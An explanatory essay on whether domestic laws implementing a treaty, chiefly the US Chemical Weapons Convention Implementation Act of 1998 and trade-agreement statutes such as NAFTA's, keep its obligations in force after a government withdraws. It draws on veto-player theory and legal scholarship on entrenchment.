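# Do domestic implementing laws keep treaty commitments alive after a government withdraws?

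## How a treaty becomes domestic law, and what leaving it changes

A treaty binds states to one another. In many countries, it does not bind people and companies until the legislature passes a statute, called implementing legislation, that gives the treaty's obligations effect in domestic law.

A president or prime minister can often take a country out of a treaty without a vote of the legislature (an executive exit), but usually cannot repeal the statute that implements it alone. The statute then stays in force even though the country no longer belongs to the treaty. A statute's lock-in is the degree to which it keeps conduct in line with the treaty after the exit. Lock-in matters for arms control, trade and climate agreements, and it would matter for any future agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) that worked through domestic rules on chips, computing power or the licensing of developers.

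The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, is a useful example of how a treaty becomes domestic law. It applies to private industry as well as armies because many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary commercial uses. The process took so long in the United States that each step is easy to see.

### From signature to statute

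The United States signed the Convention on 13 January 1993, in the last days of the first Bush administration. Signing a treaty rarely binds a state by itself. Most modern treaties take effect for a country only when it ratifies them, which means formally telling the other parties that it agrees to be bound. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, the Convention's drafters required at least two years between its opening for signature and its entry into force, partly to give governments time to pass implementing laws and make violations a crime.

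The United States took longer than that gap to ratify the Convention. A president can ratify a treaty only after two-thirds of the Senate has consented. According to the Congressional Research Service report *Chemical Weapons Convention*, committees held 13 hearings, and supporters put off a floor vote in 1996 because they were unsure they would win. The Senate consented on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, seven more than the two-thirds it needed. President Clinton ratified the Convention the next day, and it entered into force on 29 April.

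From then on the United States had obligations to other countries that its government had no domestic power to meet. Officials could declare the military's own stocks, and they declared 29,000 metric tons of poison gas. But they could not make a chemical company report its production or admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that oversees the Convention. The American declaration of May 1997 therefore left out commercial facilities, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group. Nine months later the information on those facilities was still missing, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Even in US, Treaty to Halt Chemical Arms Is Unfulfilled* noted that inspectors could not visit the American chemical industry until it was submitted. Leklem (1998), in *CWC Implementing Legislation Passed by Senate;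 Future Uncertain*, described the position as "technical non-compliance".

The *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* became law on 21 October of that year, almost eighteen months after ratification, mostly because of a dispute unrelated to chemical weapons. The Senate had passed an implementing bill unanimously in May 1997, but the House tied the legislation to sanctions over Russian help for Iran's missile programme, which Clinton threatened to veto. The legislation passed only when Congress folded it into an omnibus spending law.

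Even after the Act authorised the government to demand reports and inspections from industry, officials still had to write detailed rules before companies had to submit declarations. An executive order of June 1999 gave most of that job to the Commerce Department. The department proposed regulations in July, received comments from 18 respondents and published its rule on 30 December. The Federal Register's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999) set 30 March 2000 as the deadline for the first industry declarations, nearly three years after the Convention's own deadline.

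Other governments legislated first and joined afterwards. Australia's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1994* became law three years before the Convention took effect. Most of its provisions were to start by proclamation or, failing that, on the day the Convention entered into force. Britain followed with its own act in 1996, and it still sends industry data to The Hague on the yearly timetable set out in the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

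By 31 July 2025, 166 of the 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention had reported implementing legislation, and 130 had laws covering all of the initial measures expected of every member (OPCW, 2025). Governments report this information themselves, and when a state did not answer the yearly request, the OPCW secretariat generally carried forward its previous status (OPCW, 2025). The 27 parties that had reported no legislation would have no implementing statute left after withdrawing, unless they have one they did not report.

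### Treaties that need a statute and treaties that do not

International law generally lets each nation decide how to carry out its obligations at home, as the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* (2023) explains. In the United Kingdom and Canada, the executive makes treaties and the legislature makes law, so a ratified treaty doesn't change domestic rights or duties until a statute implements it. The French and Dutch constitutions, by contrast, allow suitable treaty provisions to apply directly in court and to prevail over ordinary statutes.

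The United States has both self-executing and non-self-executing treaties. A self-executing treaty has "automatic domestic effect as federal law upon ratification", as the Supreme Court put it in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). Courts and agencies cannot apply a non-self-executing treaty until a statute implements it. To tell the two apart, judges look at the treaty's text and at any condition the Senate attached to its consent. Lower courts have said that a treaty cannot by itself spend public money, and have suggested that it cannot by itself create a crime, because the Constitution reserves those powers to Congress. An agreement that punishes private conduct will therefore almost always need a statute.

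In the Supreme Court's *Bond v. United States* (2014), Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Chemical Weapons Convention creates obligations only for the states that joined it and has no domestic force without an act of Congress. A president alone cannot give such a treaty domestic force. Dodge (2014) notes in *Bond v. United States and Congress's Role in Implementing Treaties* that the *Medellín* court rejected a president's attempt to make a non-self-executing obligation binding on his own authority, but accepted that Congress could do so.

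When a country withdraws from a treaty that applies directly, the domestic rule would ordinarily lapse because it is the treaty itself. Oddly, a treaty that had no domestic force of its own at ratification leaves a statute behind.

### Leaving

Leaving the Chemical Weapons Convention is simple under international law. The withdrawal clause, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, lets a party leave on 90 days' notice if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must describe those events to the other members and to the UN Security Council. A president's notice counts as the country's notice, regardless of what its constitution requires.

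The American Constitution does not specify what is required to withdraw from a treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements*, presidents ended treaties together with Congress or the Senate in the nineteenth century, began to do so alone around 1900, and over the following decades acting alone became the norm. Courts have declined to rule on whether presidents may do this. President Trump followed this practice on 7 January 2026, when he signed a memorandum, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), that covered 66 bodies and agreements. The most notable was the UN's framework convention on climate change (Ahmed, 2026, *Trump withdraws US from key climate treaty, deepening global pullback*), to which the Senate had consented in 1992.

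Under Supreme Court precedent, repealing a statute requires the same procedure as enacting one. The Congressional Research Service concludes that an implementing statute would probably remain in force domestically after a president withdrew from the agreement it implements. However, Congress can include a termination clause that ends the statute when the agreement ends, as it has done for several bilateral trade agreements.

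### What it takes to undo each instrument

A government can put a promise to other countries into forms that are much easier to undo than a statute, or in principle into one that is harder. The table lists these forms from easiest to hardest to undo under American law.

| Instrument | Who can undo it | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Political commitment (a pledge with no legal force) | The president | An announcement, at any time |
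| Executive order | The president | A new order that revokes or amends the old one |
| Agency regulation | The agency that issued it, usually at the president's direction | As a rule, a published proposal, public comment and a reasoned final rule, which a court can review; foreign-affairs rules are among the exemptions |
| Statute | Congress | A majority in both houses and the president's signature, or two-thirds of both houses over a veto |
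| Constitutional provision | Congress and the states | A proposal by two-thirds of both houses, or by a convention that two-thirds of the states request, then ratification by three-quarters of the states |

By modern practice, a US president can withdraw from the Chemical Weapons Convention without Congress, even though joining it required the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. The president cannot repeal the implementing act without Congress, although that act needed only ordinary majorities to pass. The contrast is weaker in a parliamentary system, where a government with a secure majority can leave the treaty and then pass a bill to repeal the implementing act.

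The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran relied on several of these instruments. The Obama administration treated the agreement as a political commitment, so no law prevented a later president from abandoning it, and President Trump did so in May 2018. To meet the American commitments, Obama had revoked all or part of five executive orders on sanctions, which a successor could restore with a new order. Other sanctions were in statutes that Obama could not repeal, but the statutes allowed the executive to waive the sanctions for periods of between 120 days and a year, and he did so. His successor could bring those sanctions back by letting the waivers lapse.

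So a statute's place near the bottom of the table, among the instruments hardest to undo, can be misleading. Much depends on delegated authority, the power a statute gives the executive to set, change or waive the detailed rules. If a statute allows broad waivers, the executive can easily stop applying its rules, even though repealing the statute would be hard.

A single treaty can also depend on several domestic legal instruments. In the United States, the criminal ban on chemical weapons is in the 1998 Act, while the reporting thresholds and deadlines are in Commerce Department regulations. The limits on chemical imports come from emergency-powers laws and an executive order. A president who left the Convention could drop the import limits by changing that order. Removing the reporting rules would ordinarily require new rulemaking, and making it lawful for a private person to possess nerve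 gas would require an act of Congress.

### On the books, enforced, complied with

After a government leaves a treaty, the treaty's substance can disappear even if the law implementing it is never repealed. Whether the statute stays on the books, whether officials enforce it, and whether the state itself still does what the treaty required are separate outcomes that need separate evidence, because they depend on different people. The statute stays on the books if Congress does nothing. Enforcement requires inspectors, prosecutors, money and up-to-date regulations, and the president who chose to leave the treaty controls most of these.

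The statute may not cover most of the state's own conduct. The 1998 Act makes it a crime for a *person* to use or possess a chemical weapon. This provision is freestanding, meaning that it can operate whether or not the country belongs to the treaty. Sending declarations to The Hague and receiving international inspectors are acts of the government, and they make sense only while an organisation will accept the declarations and send the inspectors. A clause that needs the treaty or its organisation in this way is treaty-dependent.

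The American delay of the late 1990s shows that a statute can stay on the books without being enforced or bringing the country into compliance with the treaty. The Act became law in October 1998, but in 1999 the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, reported that companies could not start filling in their declarations until the regulations were final. It also reported that the American delegation had told the other parties in June not to expect an industry declaration that year. Throughout 1999, then, Congress had authorised the reporting duties, but no official was enforcing them and the United States was still failing to give other countries the data it owed them. This happened under an administration that had fought for the Convention and meant to comply, and a government that had withdrawn would have less reason to hurry.

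A government can also carry out parts of a treaty without an implementing law. International inspectors began checking the military stocks that the United States declared in 1997 before any implementing act existed, because the government needed no statute to report on its own weapons. Officials could also apply the 1998 Act to the letter and still break the Convention, since the Act lets the president refuse an inspection on national-security grounds, which the Convention does not allow.

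## Why a statute might outlast an exit, and why it might not

A president needs legislators' votes to repeal an implementing statute. How well the statute's rules hold up after an exit therefore depends on what legislators want and on how much the president can do alone.

### Who has to agree

*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) defines a veto player as any person or body that must agree before a policy can change. For an American statute, these are the House, the Senate and the president, unless two-thirds of both chambers override a veto. Policy is harder to change when there are more veto players and when their preferences are further apart. Tsebelis calls a player "absorbed" when its preference lies between those of two others. Such a player adds no obstacle, because any change that suits both of the others also suits it.

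The Senate formally passes bills by simple majority, but a senator can filibuster a bill (hold it up by refusing to let debate end), and it takes sixty of the hundred senators to stop this. Loosening a law therefore depends on the sixtieth senator, counting from the one keenest to loosen it. Tsebelis uses this rule to explain why the political scientist David Mayhew found no significant difference in important legislation between periods when one party held the White House and both chambers and periods when control was split. Even a dominant party usually needed votes from the other side. A president whose party runs Congress may still be unable to repeal an implementing act, but this protection depends on one of the Senate's own rules. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, point out that on one reading a simple majority of senators could lower the threshold.

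Parliamentary systems often have fewer veto players. When one party governs with a secure majority, it controls both the cabinet and the legislature, and Tsebelis counts a single veto player. In a coalition, each governing party usually counts as one, and an upper house controlled by the opposition can add another.

### A worked example

Suppose a treaty's domestic rule can range in strictness from 0 (no restriction) to 100 (a total ban) and now stands at 60. The president, who has just left the treaty, wants 20. The median House member wants 35, and the pivotal senator, the sixtieth, wants 55. Each prefers whichever of two levels is closer to their own.

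If the rule is an executive order, the president replaces it and the level falls to 20. If a statute fixes the level at 60, the president needs a bill that the other two will accept.

| Veto player | Preferred level | Levels acceptable in place of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| President | 20 | 0 to 60 |
| House median | 35 | 10 to 60 |
| Pivotal senator | 55 | 50 to 60 |

The pivotal senator wants 55, only 5 points below the present rule of 60, and so would reject anything below 50. Only levels from 50 to 60 suit all three players. The president and the House median both prefer the lowest of these, so the statute falls to 50. The example assumes that the senator, who is indifferent between 50 and 60, agrees to 50. Tsebelis shows that whoever makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer gets the level they like best among those the others will accept. If the pivotal senator wrote the bill, the statute would fall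 only to 55.

The statute preserves at least 30 of the 40 points that the president wanted to cut. The rule can still change, and the senator who protects it may not care about the treaty.

A sunset clause, which ends a statute on a set date unless the legislature renews it, would reverse the effect of the vetoes. If the statute expires, the level drops to 0. The president would rather have 20 than nothing, so he or she would sign a renewal at any level up to 40 and veto a stricter one. Restoring the old level of 60 would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

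The example assumes Congress votes on one issue at a time, which it rarely does. A repeal could pass as part of a larger package, as the chemical weapons act did, if the pivotal senator wanted something else in the package enough to accept the repeal.

### Why the votes might stay where they are

The model takes preferences as given, but a law can change what people want. This effect is the basis of Levinson and Sachs's account of entrenchment (making political change harder than it would otherwise be). Entrenchment can be formal, through legal rules about voting or repeal, or functional, through politics. Their main example of functional entrenchment is Social Security, the American state pension, which no legal barrier protects from repeal. Before it existed, older people were not an especially powerful group, but the programme gave them a benefit to defend and the means to organise. Franklin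 Roosevelt intended this, and boasted that "no damn politician" could ever scrap it.

A law can also weaken its opponents. Levinson and Sachs cite an example from *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik's study of major American reforms after enactment. Airline deregulation made the industry less cohesive and so less able to press for a return to the old cartel. Free-trade policies similarly move money, and with it influence, from firms that compete with imports to firms that export.

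Some implementing acts create many more defenders than others. Tradable emissions permits, another of Levinson and Sachs's examples, create owners who would lose an asset on repeal, while a duty to report chemical production gives almost nobody an asset to protect. Companies that have already paid for the reporting systems might not fight for repeal, but that protects a statute much less than millions of pensioners defending their benefits.

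A government can use a treaty itself to protect a policy from its successors. Moravcsik (2000), in *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes*, asked why any government would help create an outside court with power over its own conduct, as European governments did when they negotiated the European Convention on Human Rights in 1949 and 1950. He compared their positions on whether every member had to accept the court's jurisdiction and whether individuals could bring complaints. New democracies gave binding enforcement the strongest support, while long-established democracies sided with dictatorships against it.

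Moravcsik explains this as a trade-off. A government that joins gives up some freedom of action, which he calls a "sovereignty cost", and in return reduces the risk that a later government will undo what it values. The bargain appeals most to governments that fear their successors, and in 1950 the new democracies feared a return of fascism or a communist takeover.

His evidence comes from one negotiation, and the lock he describes works only if leaving the treaty is difficult. A president who can withdraw on 90 days' notice can escape it easily, which leaves the domestic statute as the only legal barrier. A government that fears its successor should therefore want both a treaty and a statute. Levinson and Sachs describe such a "double entrenchment" in banking. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, is largely insulated from elected politicians, and it agreed on minimum capital requirements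 with other central banks in the Basel Accords. A politician who wanted looser requirements had to contend with both an independent agency and an international agreement.

Habit is another reason a statute might outlast an exit. Koh (1999), in *How Is International Human Rights Law Enforced?*, distinguishes compliance from obedience. A driver who brakes on seeing a police car is complying with the speed limit, while one who keeps to it on an empty road is obeying it. Koh describes how drivers first wore seat belts to avoid tickets and injury, carmakers then added warning noises, and children eventually grew up buckling up without thinking. He argues that international rules take hold in a similar way. Governments, courts and campaigners debate a rule and settle what it means, and the rule then becomes part of domestic law and official routine.

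Withdrawal from a treaty removes some of the outside pressure to comply. If Koh is right, officials who have processed declarations for twenty years will keep processing them, and companies will keep filing them. A theory based on vetoes gives no reason to expect this, since vetoes block changes to a law but don't make anyone apply it.

Koh concedes that the process works sporadically and often fails. He later applied it to President Trump's first term, and Goldsmith (2019) concluded in *Review of Harold Hongju Koh, The Trump Administration and International Law* that Koh had overstated its power to check the president. One of Koh's own examples supports this criticism. In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs interview *US Presidential Power and Its Limits*, he described Trump's exits as "resigning without leaving" and said that the United States was still in the Iran nuclear agreement.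 But the United States restored its sanctions within months of announcing its exit.

### No legislature can promise permanence

American law follows an old British principle that one legislature cannot bind the next. In 1879 the Supreme Court applied it to an Ohio statute that had "permanently established" the town of Canfield as a county seat. The Court held that a later legislature could move the seat because every legislature has the same powers as the ones before it. Levinson and Sachs report that defenders of the rule argue that later legislators know more about current conditions and that a current majority should not be bound by a past one. So if Congress wrote into an implementing act that only a two-thirds vote could repeal it, a later Congress could still repeal it by a simple majority.

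Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, want courts and legislators to discard the rule that a legislature cannot bind its successors. They imagine a statute that bans bicycles in the park and requires a two-thirds vote of both houses for repeal. The two-thirds requirement also protects itself, so that a hostile majority can't repeal it first and the ban afterwards. They find nothing in the Constitution that forbids such a statute. They also point out that governments already bind their successors through long contracts and independent agencies, and that a state able to bind itself could make more believable promises to outsiders, including other countries. Thirteen years later, Levinson and Sachs still described the rule as the consensus among constitutional theorists.

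The dispute matters less for lock-in than one might expect. An ordinary statute stays in force until somebody repeals it, and the senator in the worked example protected the rule without any special clause. A government could also work around a statute that it couldn't repeal. Posner and Vermeule themselves mention that a later legislature could leave the bicycle ban alone and order the park police to concentrate on litter. A president could give the same order without a bill. Posner and Vermeule answer that interpreters can usually recognise such evasions, as they do with other laws, but recognising an evasion does not by itself get the ban enforced.

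Posner and Vermeule also see something like entrenchment in treaties, because a later majority in Congress cannot cancel the international obligation by passing a law. Withdrawal by the executive largely removes that protection.

Congress used a milder device in the National Emergencies Act, under which a later law overrides the Act only if it refers to the Act and declares that it does so. Posner and Vermeule call this partial entrenchment, because a simple majority can still repeal the statute but must do so openly. In an implementing act, such a clause would guard against being overridden by a vague line in a spending bill. Even this protection is uncertain, because Justice Antonin Scalia argued that such requirements do not bind later Congresses.

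### Loosening a rule without repealing it

The outcome in the example changes if the statute authorises the president to set any level from 20 to 60. The pivotal senator is still at 55, but the president chooses 20. No bill is needed, so the senator never gets a vote, and the result is the same as if the rule had been an executive order.

Congress could pass a new statute to raise the level again, but the president already has the level he wants and would veto it. The senator would then need two-thirds of both houses to tighten the rule, whereas under the fixed statute the president needed the senator's agreement to loosen it. How far the president can loosen the rule on his own depends on the lowest level the text allows. If the statute had permitted only 45 to 60, he could not have gone below 45 without a new law.

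Politicians have good reason to look for the route with the fewest vetoes. In one of Tsebelis's examples, a right-wing majority in the French parliament tried to govern by ordinance, but President Mitterrand, a political opponent, refused to sign. The majority then passed the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. After an executive withdrawal from a treaty, an American president would look for a way around Congress, and broad delegated authority provides one.

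Delegation can also protect a policy if Congress gives the power to an agency that the president cannot easily control. Levinson and Sachs cite an account of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how American agencies make rules. In that account, Democrats in Congress expected to lose the White House in 1948 and feared that a Republican president would undo the New Deal by appointing its opponents to run the agencies, so they supported procedures that made existing rules slow and difficult to change. Those procedures are less help for treaties because the Act exempts foreign-affairs rules from them.

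### When rivals are free

Many treaties are bargains in which each side accepts a limit because the others accept it too. Koh summarises a school of scholars who explain most compliance this way, arguing that states follow shared rules because each expects to do better than if everyone broke them. If a country accepted a rule for that reason, exit removes much of the reason for keeping it, because the surviving statute restrains that country but not its rivals.

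How free the other parties are depends on the treaty. When one party leaves a bilateral treaty, the other has no obligations left under it. When one state leaves a treaty with 193 members, the other 192 still owe each other the same duties, although they owe the departing state much less and some may also leave. The objection is therefore strongest for bilateral arms control and for any treaty that a state's most important rival never joined. It is weaker where a rule is worth having whatever other countries do. Moravcsik contrasts human rights agreements, which hold governments to account for what they do at home, with trade, environmental and security agreements, which mainly manage effects across borders. He found little sign that a human rights commitment lost its value as a signal at home when other states declined to accept enforcement. Similarly, a government would want a ban on private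 possession of nerve gas even if no other country had one.

Withdrawal may affect firms first. While the treaty was in force, a company with costly reporting duties could assume that its foreign competitors in member states had them too. If those competitors no longer do, the company has a commercial reason to ask Congress for relief. But a firm that has already paid to comply might prefer that its domestic competitors bear the same cost, and one that sells to countries still in the treaty might have to keep meeting the treaty's standards anyway.

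Suppose lobbying of this kind moves the pivotal senator from 55 to 30. The senator now prefers every level from 0 up to 60 to the existing rule, and stands between the president at 20 and the House median at 35, so Tsebelis would count the senator as absorbed. If the president can present Congress with a single take-it-or-leave-it bill, it passes at 20, the same level an executive order would have set. If the House writes the bill, the level stops at 35, but only because the House median wants it there. With nobody left to defend 50, the statute's protection has disappeared even though its text has not changed.

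### Predictions

These arguments disagree about what should happen after an exit, so evidence from actual exits can help to choose between them.

- If vetoes do most of the work, implementing statutes should usually survive in the United States and fall much sooner where a single party controls the legislature. Counts of how many statutes survive can test the first half of this, but not whether anyone obeyed them.
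- If delegated authority is the main weakness, presidents will seldom bother with repeal. They will change regulations, grant waivers or stop enforcing, and prohibitions written into the statute itself will outlast limits that an agency sets.
- Koh's theory requires something more than survival on paper. Officials should go on inspecting and companies should go on reporting where nobody compels them to, and more so after decades of membership than after two or three years.
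- Laws that gave a group something valuable should meet organised resistance to repeal. Laws that only impose paperwork should not.
- If free rivals undermine a statute, pressure for repeal should come from firms with foreign competitors and should grow after the exit. It should be strongest where the treaty had only two parties, and faint where the rule serves a purpose at home. A statute that lasted for many years in an exposed industry, with no lobbying against it, would count heavily against this argument.

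## What the statutes themselves say about withdrawal

The U.S. Congress put no withdrawal, termination or sunset clause in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. If a president withdrew the United States from the Convention, every section of the Act would stay in force, but those that depend on the treaty would have little practical effect.

### The crime and the chemical lists

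The Act's central ban is now section 229 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, the official compilation of federal statutes. The section makes it a crime for anyone to knowingly develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, possess, transfer or use a chemical weapon, or to threaten to use one. A court can impose a prison sentence of any length, and life imprisonment or death if someone dies as a result. The ban covers acts in the United States, acts by Americans abroad, and attacks on Americans abroad or on federal property anywhere. The Supreme Court later read the ban narrowly in *Bond v. United States*, but the statute's wording doesn't depend on U.S. membership in the Convention, so prosecutors don't have to prove membership.

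Congress also defined chemical weapons in terms that do not depend on the treaty, so a jury could convict on the same evidence before and after a withdrawal. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm through its action on life processes. It counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The Act lists the permitted purposes, which include medical research, protection against chemical attack and law enforcement.

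The Convention sorts the chemicals it monitors into three schedules. Some definitions in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title include the full lists, with twelve entries in Schedule 1 (among them sarin, mustard gas and ricin), fourteen in Schedule 2 and seventeen in Schedule 3. The definitions of "toxic chemical" and "precursor" (an ingredient used to make one) refer instead to the schedules in the Convention's annex. Those references would still make sense after an American withdrawal because the annex is a public document. The Act also identifies the Convention by its title and the date it opened for signature, which withdrawal would not change.

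Both methods could cause problems over time. The written lists change only when Congress amends them, and the 2024 printing of the Code has the same twelve Schedule 1 entries as the 1998 Act. Congress did not specify whether the references to the annex mean the 1998 version or the annex as the Convention's members later amend it. After a withdrawal, a court might be reluctant to let an organisation the United States had left change a definition in American law. These problems matter more for the reporting rules, which cover chemicals "subject to the Convention", than for the crime, because the crime's general definition covers a new nerve agent whether or not it is on a list.

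A clause ending the Act automatically on withdrawal would have been risky. The Act repealed an earlier federal crime of using chemical weapons and removed chemical weapons from the general crime of using weapons of mass destruction. Unless the clause also restored the old offences, prosecutors might have had no federal chemical weapons offence left after withdrawal.

### Whether the ban binds the government

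Most of the Act regulates private conduct. Its definition of a "person" lists individuals, companies, American states, foreign governments and other entities in the United States, but not the federal government. The Act does not require the armed forces to destroy their stockpile or the government to declare its military sites to the OPCW.

But the exemption for federal agencies suggests that the criminal ban reaches some official conduct. Agencies, and people authorised by law or by an appropriate officer, may retain, own, possess, transfer or receive a chemical weapon "pending destruction of the weapon". Congress would have had little reason to exempt soldiers and officials if the ban could never apply to them. The exemption does not extend to developing, producing, stockpiling or using a weapon, all of which the ban covers. It protects possession only while the weapon is awaiting destruction,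 so it would not cover an agency that had decided to keep its weapons permanently.

On this reading, a defence contractor who made new nerve gas shells for the army after the United States withdrew would be committing a crime, because an officer can authorise possession but not production. The definition of permitted purposes also supports this reading. It allows American military purposes that are unconnected with chemical weapons and do not rely on a chemical's toxicity, which implies that other military purposes are not allowed.

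A respectable counterargument is that courts often presume "person" in a statute excludes the federal government, and that Congress named American states and foreign governments here but not the U.S. government. This argument would protect an agency more clearly than its employees, since each employee is an individual.

Enforcement is the bigger weakness. Under the chemical weapons chapter, only the United States can seek an injunction, so an outside group could not use that clause to stop a federal weapons programme. The Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute, and it answers to the president. A later administration could prosecute the officials and contractors involved, unless the president who ordered the programme had pardoned them.

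A separate clause, section 602, restrains the government much more plainly. It bars the Secretary of Defense and every other federal officer or employee from testing chemical or biological agents on a civilian population or on human subjects, directly or by contract. Work for a permitted purpose, such as medical research, is exempt. The ban doesn't mention the Convention, and withdrawal would not change it.

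### Inspections and reports

Inspections depend on the treaty more than any other part of the Act. Congress gave the power to inspect chemical plants to teams from the OPCW's permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat. American officials only accompany them. An FBI agent must join every visit, but employees of the federal environmental and workplace-safety agencies may not.

A plant's owner can refuse an inspection "for any reason or no reason", and the government then needs a warrant. For a routine inspection, a judge must issue the warrant if officials swear to a list of facts, the first of which is that the Convention "is in force for the United States". No official could truthfully swear to that after a withdrawal, so this condition would end compulsory routine inspections just as a termination clause would.

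The Act also provides for challenge inspections, which a member of the Convention can request when it suspects another of cheating. These require a criminal search warrant based on probable cause, and the government must give the judge the requesting country's reasons. Other members could not demand such an inspection of a country that had left. The civil penalty of up to $25,000 a day for blocking an authorised inspection would remain in law, but there would be no more authorised inspections. Congress gave no American agency the power to inspect plants in the Secretariat's place.

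The reporting rules are harder to classify. Section 401 requires the government to issue regulations under which companies keep records on chemicals covered by the Convention, give access to those records and submit reports. The section does not expressly tie record-keeping to the OPCW, but it limits the reports to what officials "may reasonably require" to give the OPCW the minimum information it needs. Once the OPCW no longer expected American data, a company could argue that officials could not reasonably require any.

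That argument might succeed, but a company that relied on it would be taking a risk, because the Commerce Department's regulations would stay in force until the department changed them or a court set them aside. Wilfully failing to report carries a civil penalty of up to $5,000 per violation, and a knowing violation can bring up to a year in prison. The duty to keep records and open them to officials looks more secure. After withdrawal, the government could probably still examine chemical companies' records, but this Act would not let it send inspectors into their plants.

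The Act's protections for companies would also mostly survive. Business secrets that firms have already reported would stay exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and an official who leaked them could face up to five years in prison. A firm that lost trade secrets during a past inspection could still sue the United States for compensation.

The State Department is the "national authority", the government's liaison with the OPCW and its other members. An exit would remove most of that liaison work, but the department would still have to carry out the Act with Commerce, Defense, Energy and Justice. The president chooses by executive order which agencies write and revise the rules. The president could reassign that work after an exit, but leaving it unassigned would breach the Act, under which the president "shall" designate agencies.

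### References to a repealed law

An implementing statute can become outdated even if the government stays in the treaty and Congress never repeals the statute. The 1998 Act relies in several places on the Export Administration Act of 1979, most of which Congress has since repealed. Section 211, for example, lets the president take away a person's right to export goods or technology if he finds, after a hearing, that the person has violated the chemical weapons ban. Congress defined "goods or technology" by reference to section 16 of the 1979 law, which a note in the U.S. Code now marks as "former".

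A court could probably still use the old definition, since anyone can look up the text. The sanctions in section 103 are a bigger problem. If an OPCW inspector's misconduct makes the United States liable for damages, the government must use its powers under section 6 of the 1979 law to block certain exports to that inspector for at least ten years. Powers in a repealed law are harder to reuse than definitions, so the government would probably have to find another legal basis for the ban.

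Congress could correct these references with a short amendment. But legislators have less reason to maintain an implementing act after the country leaves the treaty, and in this case they let the references become outdated while the country was still a member.

### Trade laws that end with the agreement

Congress has usually handled trade agreements differently. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from Free Trade Agreements* (2016) found that most of the American laws implementing them provide for the repeal of most or all of their own provisions if the agreement terminates. For example, the provisions of the law implementing the agreement with Colombia "cease to have effect" on the date the agreement terminates (quoted in Peck, *Withdrawing from NAFTA*, 2019). Because that agreement has only two parties, it terminates when either withdraws.

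An agreement with several parties needs more careful wording because one country can leave while the rest stay. The law for CAFTA-DR, a trade agreement between the United States, five Central American countries and the Dominican Republic, therefore has two clauses. One stops the law from applying to a partner that leaves. The other ends the whole law, except for the termination clause itself, if the agreement ceases to be in force for the United States.

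These clauses suit trade, where a country usually cuts tariffs in return for cuts by others. But they also let a president end statutory provisions just by sending a notice of withdrawal, if he has the power to withdraw alone.

Even then, tariffs might not change at once. Under section 125 of the Trade Act of 1974, import duties set under an agreement stay in place for a year after the United States leaves it, unless the president restores the earlier rates sooner. The president must also recommend new rates to Congress within 60 days. The Congressional Research Service notes that a court might strike down automatic repeal clauses on the grounds that they let a president undo a law without the vote of both houses that the Constitution requires. The clauses also repeal only the provisions they name, so other laws that happen to match the agreement would stay in force.

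### The argument over NAFTA

The 1993 law for the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) between the United States, Canada and Mexico is much less clear, because Congress did not state what would happen if the United States itself withdrew. Under section 109(b), the law's main provisions stop applying to a country for any period in which that country "ceases to be a NAFTA country". The law defines only Canada and Mexico as NAFTA countries, each for as long as the agreement is in force for it and "the United States applies the Agreement to" it.

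This became a practical question in 2016, when Donald Trump won the presidency after threatening to leave NAFTA. Two law professors, Julian Ku and John Yoo, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Trump might be stuck with NAFTA* (2016) that he could not end American participation without Congress. If he announced an exit anyway, they wrote, the implementing laws "would remain unchanged". Canada and Mexico could then put up barriers to American products while their own products kept preferential treatment, an outcome they called "the worst trade deal in American history". They did not discuss section 109(b).

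*US Presidential Power to Terminate Trade Agreements* (2016), a reply on a trade-law blog, objected that they had confused leaving the agreement, which a president can arguably do alone, with repealing the statute.

Peck disagrees that the statute would survive, and her argument depends on what it means for the United States to "apply" the agreement. She concedes that the Senate's report on the bill seems to describe only an exit by Canada or Mexico. But that reading would make the words about the United States applying the agreement redundant, and courts try to give every phrase in a statute some effect.

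Peck interprets the phrase using a document that the Clinton administration sent to Congress with the bill and that Congress approved in the act itself. In it, the administration said that if Canada or Mexico left NAFTA's side agreements on labour and the environment, it would consult Congress, give notice of withdrawal from NAFTA and "cease to apply that Agreement" to the country concerned. She infers that withdrawal is one way for the United States to stop applying the agreement. If so, a lawful American withdrawal for any other reason would also trigger section 109(b), with the same result as under the clearer CAFTA-DR law.

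Peck's reading is stronger because it explains words that Ku and Yoo ignore. The Congressional Research Service had reached a similar view more cautiously in 2016. However, Peck also argues that a president has no power to withdraw from NAFTA without Congress, since the Constitution gives Congress control of foreign commerce. People affected by an exit could therefore argue in court that an unlawful withdrawal does not trigger the clause and that the statute remains in force. No court settled the matter before the three countries replaced NAFTA in 2020.

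Congress had by then written the opposite rule in plain words. A year after NAFTA's implementing act, it passed the act that brought the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements into American law. Under that act, Congress's approval of the WTO agreement ends "if, and only if" a joint resolution withdrawing it becomes law, which takes the same steps as passing a statute. According to the House report that Peck quotes, the committee did not want to leave the decision "totally in the hands of the Executive Branch". She concludes that the domestic rules would continue even if a president gave notice that the United States was leaving the WTO.

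### A ban that another country can lift

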